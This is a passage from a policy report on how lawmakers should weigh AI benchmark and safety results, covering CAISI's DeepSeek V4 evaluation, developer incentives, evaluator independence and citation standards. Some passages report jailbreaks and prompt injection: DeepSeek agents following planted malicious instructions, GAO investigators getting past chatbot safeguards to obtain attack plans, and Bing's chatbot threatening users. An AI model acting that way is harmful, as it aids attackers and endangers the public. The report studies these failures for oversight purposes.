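Outsiders cannot check all of CAISI's evidence. CAISI built PortBench and keeps the tasks private, and as of May 2026 it had promised but not yet published a full description. ARC-AGI-2 is somewhat easier to trust because an outside body, the ARC Prize Foundation, wrote it, although some third parties may have seen the tasks. V4's score on the hacking test is partly estimated, because CAISI ran only some of the challenges and used its statistical model for the rest.

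CAISI took some steps to address these concerns. It says that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not choose them for their results. But it does not say where or when it recorded that commitment, so readers have to take its word for that too. It also reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond score, which makes a faulty set-up less likely. One of its charts shows the tests DeepSeek chose beside tests on which V4 lags, but leaves out the ones on which V4 did well. Someone who copied the chart without the full table would make V4 look weaker than CAISI found it to be.

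CAISI's cost comparison is narrow. CAISI found V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with V4's cost ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model in the comparison, because CAISI excluded others that cost much more per token or did much worse on public tests. CAISI also counted only tasks that both models solved, and used the developers' own list prices.

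Those prices make the result depend heavily on the type of work. DeepSeek charges $1.74 per million tokens of new input, more than twice OpenAI's $0.75. For input the service has already stored, it charges $0.0145 per million, about a fifth of OpenAI's price. Output costs $3.48 per million tokens from DeepSeek and $4.50 from OpenAI. A task with 50,000 tokens of new input and 20,000 of output would cost about 16 cents with V4 and 13 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. If the model also reread a million stored tokens, as an agent might over a long task, the total would be about 17 cents with V4 and 20 cents with GPT-5.4 mini.

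CAISI's political position is another reason for caution about its results. CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which also administers export controls on chips, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. When CAISI published its September 2025 evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates", according to NIST. CAISI may find it awkward to publish results that contradict his claim.

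CAISI has nonetheless published some results that favor Chinese models. In September 2025, it found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. Seven months later, it reported that DeepSeek's V4 was usually the cheaper option. It also called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and its table includes every test on which V4 beat Opus 4.6. In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested the hacking abilities of a model from Moonshot, another Chinese company, for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A joint test makes it harder for either government to shape the result, though this one covered only hacking.

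CAISI's estimate is better supported than any of the figures Congress heard in 2025, because CAISI stated its method, reported scores that favour each side, and used the same scaffold and budgets for every model. A careful analyst would still describe the gap as "about eight months on CAISI's tests" and mention that V4 was roughly level with Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics.

### Gaps measured in per cent

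Other estimates express the gap as a percentage, which usually makes it sound much smaller. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 put it at 2.7%, based on the top American and Chinese ratings on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers.

If the leading model has a rating of 1,500, a gap of 2.7% is about 40 points. By the formula given earlier for LMArena ratings, the American model would win about 56% of votes between the two. That is a modest advantage in people's preferences, and it is weak evidence of whether a model can complete a long programming task.

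A percentage of a rating is also hard to interpret because the scale has no natural zero. If LMArena added 1,000 points to every rating, each model would win as many votes as before, but the gap would shrink from 2.7% to 1.6%. CAISI's scale has no natural zero either, so V4's 800 being 20% below Opus 4.6's 999 doesn't mean V4 is 20% less capable.

The two kinds of measure already gave different results for R1. Guo and colleagues reported that in January 2025, R1 tied with o1 for first place on a version of LMArena's ranking that adjusts for style. On Anthropic's tests, R1 was six months behind. Both results could be right, because LMArena measured which answers people liked and Anthropic's tests measured skills such as hacking.

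Later figures are just as mixed. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews, cites Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6% for June 2026, down from 9% in May. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3% in China Daily, a state newspaper with an obvious interest in reporting a small gap. A month later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

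Estimates given in months also differ. In April 2026, Kyle Chan, another witness before the Select Committee, said that China's top models lagged by "several months or more". The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated 3 to 12 months, according to a Chinese summary, Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). A range that wide reflects how much the estimate depends on the test. The think tank also cited SWE-bench Pro scores that put leading Chinese models only 5 to 10 points behind American ones. In July, CAISI (2026) found the Chinese model GLM-5.2 about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December.

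### Which policies depend on the answer?

The case for export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, depends less on the lag than the debate suggests. The Select Committee quoted a lag of three months and recommended expanding the controls. Clark estimated six months and asked Congress to strengthen them. Allen and Fist, whose estimates were as long or longer, also wanted to keep them. They all support the controls despite citing lags as different as three months and eight, so the length of the lag is probably not what persuades them.

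A short lag can support opposite arguments about export controls. One person may conclude that the controls have failed, and another that the United States can't risk loosening them. To settle the matter, they would need to know how far behind China would be without the controls, which no benchmark measures.

R1 is a particularly poor test of the policy. Allen explained that Nvidia sold China slightly weakened chips that complied with the first set of controls, and that officials did not close this loophole until October 2023. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on such chips. Its success therefore shows more about the loophole than about the stricter rules that followed. Allen thought the larger threat was China's progress in making its own AI chips, and a model's benchmark scores are at best indirect evidence of that.

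The lag matters much more for plans that depend on having time to prepare. Fist proposed that American companies tell the government and operators of critical infrastructure when their newest models gain new hacking abilities, then use those models to find and fix software flaws before others catch up. Defenders might have time to repair many systems if the lag is eight months, but might have to concentrate on the most important ones if it is two. This plan depends on the lag in hacking, which could differ from CAISI's average across five subjects.

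Procurement bans mostly rest on grounds other than how capable the models are. The Congressional Research Service lists two bills from 2025, H.R. 1121 and S. 765, that would keep DeepSeek's products off government devices. Concerns about where user data goes and how far the Chinese government controls the company apply whether DeepSeek is two months behind or ahead. The United States used similar reasoning in 2024, when the Department of Commerce banned the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software. Just Security notes that the department based the ban on Russia's legal power over the company, not on how well the software worked.

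A ban that also covered copies of V4 running on American computers would need different evidence, because those copies don't have to send any data to China. Security tests are more relevant here than capability scores. In CAISI's September 2025 evaluation, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Results like these could justify keeping a model out of government systems even if it led every capability benchmark. But CAISI tested DeepSeek's 2025 models, so an agency deciding about V4 would need to run the tests again.

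Capability and price still affect how much the government would lose from a ban. If V4 does a particular job as well as the American alternative for less money, an agency gives up more by excluding it. An agency that wanted help with science questions could learn something from V4's near-tie with Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond, but the 16-point gap on PortBench would be more relevant to one that wanted to rewrite old software.

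## How much weight should lawmakers give developers' own results?

Lawmakers can't ignore developers' results, because they are the only evidence on many questions about new models. But companies have reasons to slant what they report, and not always in the same direction. How much weight a result deserves depends on what the company stood to gain from it and what a lawmaker plans to do with it.

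### The cost of waiting for independent proof

A developer can test a model long before anyone outside the company sees it. Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version, shortly before its public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Some of the most serious risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Apollo argues that the problem behind the break-in at Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to place its own staff inside AI companies, but its point about timing still holds.

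Developers also tend to know how to get the best performance from their models, so a lawmaker who always relies on an independent score when it is lower could underestimate what a determined attacker might achieve with the model.

Waiting can delay action too. In 2024, Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that too high a standard can make the evidence harder to get. Their argument has five steps:

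1. The existing evidence is skewed, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers study what is easy to measure. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023.
2. A lack of evidence is therefore weak reassurance. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it.
3. Companies have a reason not to write down dangers, because opponents can use the documents against them in court.
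4. Governments can correct this with process rules, which control how developers work, for example by making them register models or report incidents. These rules usually impose a lighter burden than substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems.
5. Uncertainty can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence.

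Casper and colleagues compare some calls for more evidence about AI with the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries. The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but it doesn't show that any particular request for evidence is insincere. Their distinction between the two kinds of rule is more useful. They respond to critics who worry about the burden by saying that leading developers have already promised to do much of this work. That response is stronger for model registration than for outside risk assessments, which require scarce experts and could delay a release.

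A company's own report of a danger can justify asking for more information, even if the same report would be too weak to justify a ban. Lawmakers do not have to trust developers to use reports in this way.

### Why a company's test can sound official

Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that companies' tests borrow authority from technical standards. They use NIST's definition of a standard as an agreed way to carry out a technical process, developed by experts in the subject and typically approved by a recognised professional body. AI evaluations are technical, but many lack the agreement, the subject experts and the approval.

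OpenAI itself organised the verification of SWE-bench Verified, though the name suggests official approval. When OpenAI abandoned the test, nobody had the authority to retire it for everyone else.

Abdu and Jacobs also worry about who decides what counts as competence. When AI researchers treat a bar exam score as a measure of legal ability, they take over a judgement that lawyers would normally make. The same score may then serve as advertising, as a tool for governing AI and as evidence for or against regulation.

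A score can be correct even if no standards body has approved the test, and many of the scores that outsiders have checked were close to the developer's figure. Lawmakers who are concerned about the lack of approval should be slower to treat a benchmark as an official measure of safety or skill, but it gives them no new reason to think the developer got the number wrong.

Contracts that ban customers from testing a product can give lawmakers a stronger reason to doubt the developer's results. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes an AI start-up that offered a prominent law school a licence that banned any "test or review" of the product. The two sides removed the ban in last-minute negotiations. Federal agencies have more protection, because White House rules require them to test high-impact AI systems before using them. If a vendor's other customers have signed such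 a ban, the absence of complaints about its published scores is very weak evidence that the scores are accurate.

### Can any benchmark show that a model is safe?

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) go further in *Beyond Benchmarks*, arguing that no current benchmark can guarantee how a model will behave after release, whoever runs the test. Because engineers understand the physics of crashes, they know that a car that withstands one at 100 km/h should also withstand a slower one. Nobody has a comparable theory connecting a language model's test answers with its behaviour in use.

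In one experiment, researchers gave 11 open models 160 requests that a safe model should refuse. They wrote 20 versions of each request, changing the surrounding instructions and formatting but not the harmful content, and used another AI model to grade the 35,200 answers. For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least five percentage points between the best and worst versions, and for Mixtral 8x7B it varied by 20. A developer that tried several prompts could therefore publish a higher safety score without changing its model.

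They are right that a benchmark can't provide a guarantee. Suppose a model refuses all *n* requests in a safety test, and the requests are a random sample of the harmful ones it will receive in use. The highest failure rate consistent with that result, at the 95% level, is roughly:

maximum failure rate = 3 / *n*

Stanovsky and colleagues drew their requests from a benchmark of 5,694. Even a perfect score on the full set would be consistent with a failure rate of about 0.05%, or some 500 harmful answers per million requests. Attackers also reword a request until something works, rather than sending requests at random.

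But lawmakers seldom need a guarantee. Regulators approve medicines without being able to predict every patient's reaction, and then watch for side effects. The objection is also much weaker when a test shows that a model *can* do something dangerous, because one success is enough to establish the ability. It is much harder to predict from a safety score how a model will respond to millions of strangers.

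Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, proposes judging an AI safety evaluation as scientists judge any experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. By this standard, the experiment by Stanovsky and colleagues is good evidence that a safety score from a single prompt is fragile. It is weaker evidence about today's leading systems, because the models they tested were much smaller.

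They propose regulating AI by its use instead of by its benchmark scores. High-risk uses such as medical diagnosis would need human oversight and audits of the system's outputs in actual use, while low-risk uses would need only warnings. That could work well for a hospital's diagnostic tool. It would help less with a general-purpose model that might assist hackers, because lawmakers want to know about that danger before release, when there are no such outputs to audit.

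### Which way would the company want to exaggerate?

A company that publishes a test result has several audiences, and what it would like each of them to believe can differ.

| Audience | What the company may gain from | A case where the incentive was present |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers and investors | Overstating ability | Meta advertised a score from a version of Llama 4 that the public could not download |
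| Regulators and courts | Understating danger | Anthropic's public risk report left out doubts about its AI speedup that a private version included |
| Legislators writing new rules | Stressing danger, if the rules would hurt rivals more | Anthropic gave Congress its private tests of DeepSeek's R1 while asking for stronger export controls |

These cases show that a company had something to gain, but they don't prove that the incentive changed a result.

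Given these incentives, no single discount can be right for every result. Suppose an analyst subtracted three points from every developer's score on SWE-bench Pro. Based on the Center for AI Safety's results, that would be about right for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's own tool, too large for Claude Opus 4.5, and in the wrong direction for Claude Opus 4.6. If a company has understated a danger, a lawmaker also needs to adjust its estimate upwards.

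A result that runs against the reporter's interest deserves more weight. Suppose a lawmaker starts out thinking it equally likely that a new model does or does not have some dangerous ability. The developer then announces what its own test found. By Bayes' rule:

chance that a report of danger is right = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* is how often the company reports danger when the danger exists, and *b* is how often it reports danger when there is none. The table uses invented numbers for two companies, one that wants to look safe and one that gains from alarm.

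| | Wants to look safe | Gains from alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Reports danger when it exists (*a*) | 50% | 90% |
| Reports danger when it does not (*b*) | 5% | 40% |
| Chance that a report of danger is right | 91% | 69% |
| Chance that a report of no danger is right | 66% | 86% |

The first company's warning is worth more than the second's, and the second company's reassurance is worth more than the first's.

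OpenAI's study of contamination in SWE-bench Verified found that both OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 and its rivals' models had seen some of the tasks. The finding about GPT-5.2 deserves somewhat more weight than the one about the rivals' models, because OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent a flaw in its own model's scores.

In practice it can be hard to tell whether a company gains more from a warning or a reassurance. News that a model is good at hacking may alarm a regulator but attract a customer who wants to find flaws in its own software. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, notes that parts of today's evaluation systems grew out of efforts to market new models. A lawmaker who thought the company in the example was equally likely to be of either type would put the chance that its warning was right at about 76% and the chance that its reassurance was right at 72%. Companies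 can also admit a small weakness to make their larger claims more believable.

### Are outside evaluators independent?

Outside evaluators do not share some of these incentives, but they have ties and interests of their own. Huo (2026) reported for NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with such groups despite questions about the field's independence and the state of its science.

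In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations that called on companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman traced links between the forum's members, AI companies and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk. He argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and give to charities, that the charities set up evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks whether people would trust an evaluator of oil companies with similar connections.

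Curi reports two ties between AI companies and METR, which investigated the Hugging Face incident. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and an Anthropic employee left to work at METR. METR says that it takes no money from the leading AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the research community is small and that former employees are well suited to judging what models can do.

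Bak-Coleman shows that the connections exist but doesn't show that they have distorted any result. It isn't clear which way they would distort one, since a former employee might go easy on old colleagues, while a donor who fears a catastrophe might welcome an alarming finding. METR's published work on Anthropic doesn't lean consistently either way. METR criticised the company's evidence in May 2026 and later agreed that the catastrophic risk from its models was low. But Bak-Coleman also cares whether the public would trust the evaluators, which depends only partly on a good record. He borrows a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy: whether a reasonable outsider would have materially less trust in the assessment if METR published its staff's conflicts in full.

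The weight should depend on how easily others can repeat the result. Someone who suspects the Center for AI Safety of bias in its SWE-bench Pro scores can run the same public tasks on the same models. A judgement that a company poses a low risk of catastrophe is much harder to repeat. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes the science of losing control of AI as "nascent" and says that companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. The evaluator's independence matters most for judgements like these, because readers have to take more on trust.

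Evaluators also depend on companies for access. In September 2026, Sam Altman promised that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. The programme OpenAI announced in November gave staff from four organisations narrower access, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such arrangements, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

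Even generous access would not guarantee that an evaluator's conclusion is sound, a distinction Brookings makes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). An evaluator could spend months inside a company and still reach a weak conclusion because the test was poor. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to return also has a reason to keep it happy.

Government bodies don't need a company's money, but they answer to politicians. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House recently had staff at CAISI, the government's testing centre (called CAISSI in the article), report informally to a White House office.

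Independent findings don't always change much, either. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, examined 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and other outside groups. The researchers, led by Casper, identified 179 findings of significant risk in particular companies' models. For 154 of these, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Companies may have fixed some problems without announcing it or crediting the evaluator, so the true share without a response could be lower. Of 211 adverse findings that the researchers could track, 40 had some documented effect on government policy, and only one of those involved binding action.

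### What government investigators found for themselves

In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, published evidence it had gathered without AI developers' help. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it to examine how people could misuse commercial AI. In spring 2026, its investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and tried to get help planning violent attacks. All four systems resisted at some point, but the investigators got around the safeguards with common techniques. Within 12 hours, each system had produced a plan that GAO judged feasible after consulting experts and doing its own research.

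These tests answer a question that developers' safety scores often miss. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), one company reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts. It said that about a third had received harmless answers, a third refusals, and a third redirections towards something less harmful. Counted prompt by prompt, the safeguards look almost perfect, yet the investigators still got what they wanted. If a model gave useful help in response to just 1% of prompts, and each prompt were an independent attempt, someone who sent 300 would succeed at least once about 95% of the time:

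1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.95

GAO's tests are much weaker evidence of how often safeguards fail, because GAO ran only one test on each system. If every attempt had the same chance of success, four successes out of four would be consistent, at the 95% level, with a true success rate as low as 47%. For any one system, a single success is consistent with a rate as low as 5%. Lawmakers therefore can't use the results to rank the four companies, and GAO did not publish which system produced which plan. Anthropic disputed the comparison between models, FedScoop reports.

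GAO also had no comparison group working without AI, so its tests can't show how much the AI systems added to what a determined person could already do. It acknowledged that the information wasn't new, but said the systems had assembled it in hours rather than weeks or months. A 2023 study by RAND, a research institute, shows why a comparison matters. Ho and colleagues cite its finding that access to a language model did not make plans for biological attacks more viable than access to the internet alone. That result doesn't refute GAO's, because models have improved greatly since then and the two studies covered different kinds of attack.

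Anthropic objected that it could not verify GAO's findings, and Google objected that GAO had tested earlier models (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*). GAO sensibly withheld its prompts for safety reasons, but this prevents outsiders, including the companies, from repeating the tests. Legislators usually have the same difficulty with developers' results.

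Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027, plans to hold one of her first hearings on AI risks. For a hearing on whether safeguards can fail, GAO's tests are better evidence than a company's assurance, because investigators with no product to sell used the systems as a member of the public could. This was possible only because the systems were already on sale. For an unreleased model, the committee would still need results from the developer or from an evaluator the developer had given access.

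## What should a policymaker require before citing a result?

Policymakers can rarely rerun a developer's test, but they can ask a few questions about a score before citing it. American law seems to leave this checking to the judgement of the witness who quotes a score to Congress or the legislator who writes one into a bill's findings. Researchers and government bodies have proposed standards for reporting test results, and policymakers could adapt parts of them for citing results.

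### Rules that already exist

The Information Quality Act of 2000 requires federal agencies to set standards for the accuracy and objectivity of the information they publish, and lets people harmed by an error request a correction. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to rely on "gold standard science", meaning research that is reproducible, open about its uncertainty and free of conflicts of interest. A developer testing its own model would struggle to meet the last condition. Both rules bind federal agencies but not Congress, so they could apply to CAISI if it published a company's score, but not to a senator who cited the same score.

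The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, requires companies to have evidence for their advertising claims. In April 2025 it announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC cited independent tests in which the tool was 53% accurate on general-purpose text. A launch announcement that promotes a product with a benchmark score might count as advertising, but testimony to a congressional committee normally would not.

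House rules require witnesses to disclose mainly financial information, such as federal grants and contracts, so a witness can comply fully and still quote a benchmark score without naming the model version. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is more relevant, but it applies to developers, not to the officials who quote them.

European rules go further on test quality. As the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result reflects what the test was meant to measure and not a flaw in the set-up. These requirements apply to developers that follow the code and include no guidance for a member of parliament on what to check before quoting a result.

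### Does the test match the claim?

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, suggests that policymakers ask exactly what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim.

The first question is whether the claim concerns something a test can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, or something abstract, such as intelligence. High scores on arithmetic tests are good evidence that a model can serve as a calculator, but high scores on olympiad mathematics problems are much weaker evidence that a model is intelligent, because intelligence includes a great deal that these problems don't test.

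For the third question, Salaudeen and colleagues list five kinds of validity. They use GPQA, the graduate-level science test described earlier, to show how a respected benchmark can fall short.

| Kind of validity | Question to ask | A gap in GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | It does not cover varied types of reasoning |
| Criterion | Do the results agree with a trusted measure? | Nobody has shown that scores track established tests of reasoning |
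| Construct | Does the test measure the intended ability? | Multiple-choice answers may not capture deeper analysis |
| External | Do the results carry over to other settings? | It has no tasks from outside science, such as logic puzzles |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? | Readers may assume that a high scorer has general expertise |

Whether these gaps matter depends on the claim. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that a high GPQA score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A developer would need more evidence, for example from medicine and engineering, to claim that the model can answer specialised questions across the sciences. The score provides little support for a claim of general reasoning ability.

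The raters describe their ratings as subjective, and another reader could rate differently. Even the narrowest claim assumes that the model had not seen the questions during training. But the method works well on loose statements. For example, the California Assembly staff's sentence about graduate-level research made a broad claim and named no test, so it fails at the second question, before anyone has to argue about validity.

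Government scientists at NIST have noticed the same mismatch. They give the example of a developer that makes a claim about a model's mathematical reasoning when the benchmark measured how accurately the model answered mathematics problems.

A claim can pass all three Stanford questions and still mislead. Meta claimed, in effect, that people liked Llama 4 Maverick's answers, which is what LMArena tests, but the score belonged to a version that the public could not download. The questions deal with what a score means, so a policymaker also needs to know who ran the test, on which version and how.

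### What a full account of a test contains

*STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out what a developer should report about its tests of chemical and biological risk. Its creators consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and produced 28 criteria in six groups. Some are alternatives, such as different questions for human and automated grading. A developer that met them all would:

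- explain which danger the test relates to and show a sample question
- describe the questions and how it graded the answers
- name the exact model version, the active safeguards and the methods used to get the best performance
- give the number of runs and the uncertainty
- compare the model with human experts, or explain why it did not
- state what it concluded and what result would have changed its mind.

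In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked how close developers came. They chose the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. For most of the tests, two of the researchers graded the reporting independently, then all three settled any disagreements. They also invited the companies to object.

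Reed and colleagues used the best reporting from any of the three companies on each of 23 criteria. On that basis, the developers fully met eight criteria, partly met eight and missed seven. No company gave a sample question, full details of how it got the best performance from its model, or a specific result that would have disproved its conclusion.

The reporting on any single test was much less complete than this combined record. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most 5 of 19. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they were judging the companies by their own standard. The companies published these system cards before STREAM existed, so the results are better evidence of what information readers lacked than of any company's failure to follow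 a rule.

A missing detail can hide a real difference between models. OpenAI tested o1 and o3 on fixing problems in virology laboratory procedures, and both scored 59% when they had to choose a single correct answer. SecureBio, the non-profit that made the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader who saw only OpenAI's figures could have concluded that o3, the newer model, was no better than o1 at this work.

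The California Report's statement that o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists is probably based on the same test. If so, o3 beat nearly all the experts while getting more than half the questions wrong. Both facts matter to a legislator judging how much reliable help the model could give.

Adding a human comparison can also introduce an error. Google reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results without any expert scores. When Reed and colleagues added them, the model appeared to beat experts on three of six tests and roughly match them on the rest. But on the virology test, the experts had answered in the harder format and Gemini in the easier one, as the researchers note below their chart, so that comparison is biased in the model's favor.

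A document with a section on safety may contain very little of this information. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation for the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face. About 75% had fields for safety, but developers often filled them with general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without explaining how they had tested the model. More popular models were no better documented than less popular ones.

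According to STREAM, others could easily extend it to subjects such as hacking. But it measures only how well a developer reports a test, so a company could earn full marks by carefully describing a bad test.

### Showing readers what is missing

STREAM mainly helps the people who write system cards and the specialists who assess them. *Evaluation Cards* is also meant for readers who have only a few minutes, and its website attaches four signals to published results.

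| Signal | What it tells a reader | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether basic settings for a rerun are missing | Ignores hardware and some other sources of variation |
| Completeness | How much of a 28-item description is available | Measures how much documentation exists, not how good the test is |
| Provenance | Whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and known risks of the benchmark | Relies on what the reporting organisation says about its relationship to the developer |
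| Comparability | Whether scores differ between testers or set-ups | Uses the same 5% threshold for every test and ignores sampling error |

Readers see a plain-language summary unless they ask for the technical view. The technical view would give a researcher a list of missing settings, while a legislator's aide would read in the summary, "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The summary also states what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use.

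The site also traces a headline score to the part of the test that produced it. For example, a reader might see that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a family of mathematics tests. According to the site's record, this is the model's accuracy on one section of MATH-500, one test in that family, as reported in a collection by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A policymaker who cited the score as a result for MATH as a whole would be claiming more than the evidence shows.

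The researchers chose not to assign grades or pass marks, which avoids false precision but leaves a busy reader to decide how much each warning matters. In their audit, 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting, so the reproducibility warning appears on nearly all of them and doesn't help much in choosing between two scores. The provenance signal helps more because it separates results reported only by the developer from those with an outside source.

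### Where the official guidance stands

NIST's guidance could eventually give these ideas official backing. Comments on its January draft on automated benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, closed on 31 March 2026, but NIST does not seem to have issued a final version by early December. The guidance that the international network of government testers completed in July still linked to the January draft.

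The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff, but also asked for comments from people who use evaluation reports, including business decision-makers and procurement specialists.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises defining an ability before testing it. This advice is also useful to policymakers, because the definition limits the claims that the result can support. If a tester set out to measure skill at answering science questions, a witness should not cite the result as evidence of skill at research. But the network's document does not cover how to interpret results, and it refers readers elsewhere for much of the advice on testing AI agents, which produce many of the scores in policy debates.

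NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) concerns uplift, which is how much an AI system improves what a person can do compared with existing tools such as a web search. A lawmaker worried about biological weapons usually wants to know this, but a benchmark score can provide only part of the answer. In November, NIST opened a second draft for comment until 22 February 2027.

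The "SI" in the title stands for "super intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". CAISI therefore became CAISSI, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Anyone looking for the government's evaluations now has to search under both names.

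### A standard for citing a score

None of these proposals covers how an official should cite a result. The eight-part standard below combines them with lessons from the cases described earlier. The combination is new, and no government body has adopted it.

| What to state | Where the idea comes from | A case where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | *Evaluation Cards* | Hobbhahn gave the Senate training speedups without saying that Anthropic had measured them |
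| The versions of the model and the benchmark | *STREAM (ChemBio)* for the model, *Evaluation Cards* for the benchmark | Meta's LMArena score belonged to an unreleased version of Llama 4 |
| The settings | *STREAM (ChemBio)* and *Evaluation Cards* | GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 changed places on SWE-bench Pro |
| What the score is compared with | *STREAM (ChemBio)* | GPT-4's "top 10%" on the bar exam depended on which candidates it was ranked against |
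| The uncertainty | *STREAM (ChemBio)* | News reports shortened METR's range of 1.1x to 2.9x to "twice" |
| The date | New in this synthesis | In August 2023 Congress's researchers quoted an index from April that described progress as marginal |
| Any independent check of the score or the test | *Evaluation Cards* for the score; checking the test is new | Meserole cited SWE-bench Verified after OpenAI had given it up |
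| The exact claim that the result supports | Salaudeen and colleagues | Assembly staff credited models with graduate-level research |

An official often won't be able to find all eight. The citation should then include the words "not stated" or "no independent check found". This lets officials apply the standard to results that only a developer can produce, and an aide who copies the figure and those words into another document can see what is missing.

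The independent check needs to cover the test as well as the score. Someone could fill in the other seven items correctly for a SWE-bench Verified result without mentioning that many of the benchmark's tasks are faulty.

The exact claim includes its units, which were ambiguous in Clark's testimony.

### Asking for more when more depends on the number

An error in a speech does less damage than an error in a law, so policymakers should require stronger evidence when an error would have greater consequences. The four levels below are also part of the synthesis.

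| Use of the result | What to require |
|---|---|
| Background remark | The tester, the model version, the date and a claim no broader than the test |
| Bill finding | All eight items, with any gaps stated |
| Legal threshold | All eight items with no important gaps, plus fixed settings, held-out questions, an independent tester and a procedure for replacing the test |
| Sanction against a company | Everything above, plus a repeat test of the version in question, an allowance for error and a chance for the company to challenge the result |

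A finding in a statute may remain long after the model it describes is no longer available, whereas a speaker can correct a background remark the next day. Drafters should therefore write a date such as "as of June 2026" into the sentence, or describe the trend and put the score in the committee report, where staff can include the full citation.

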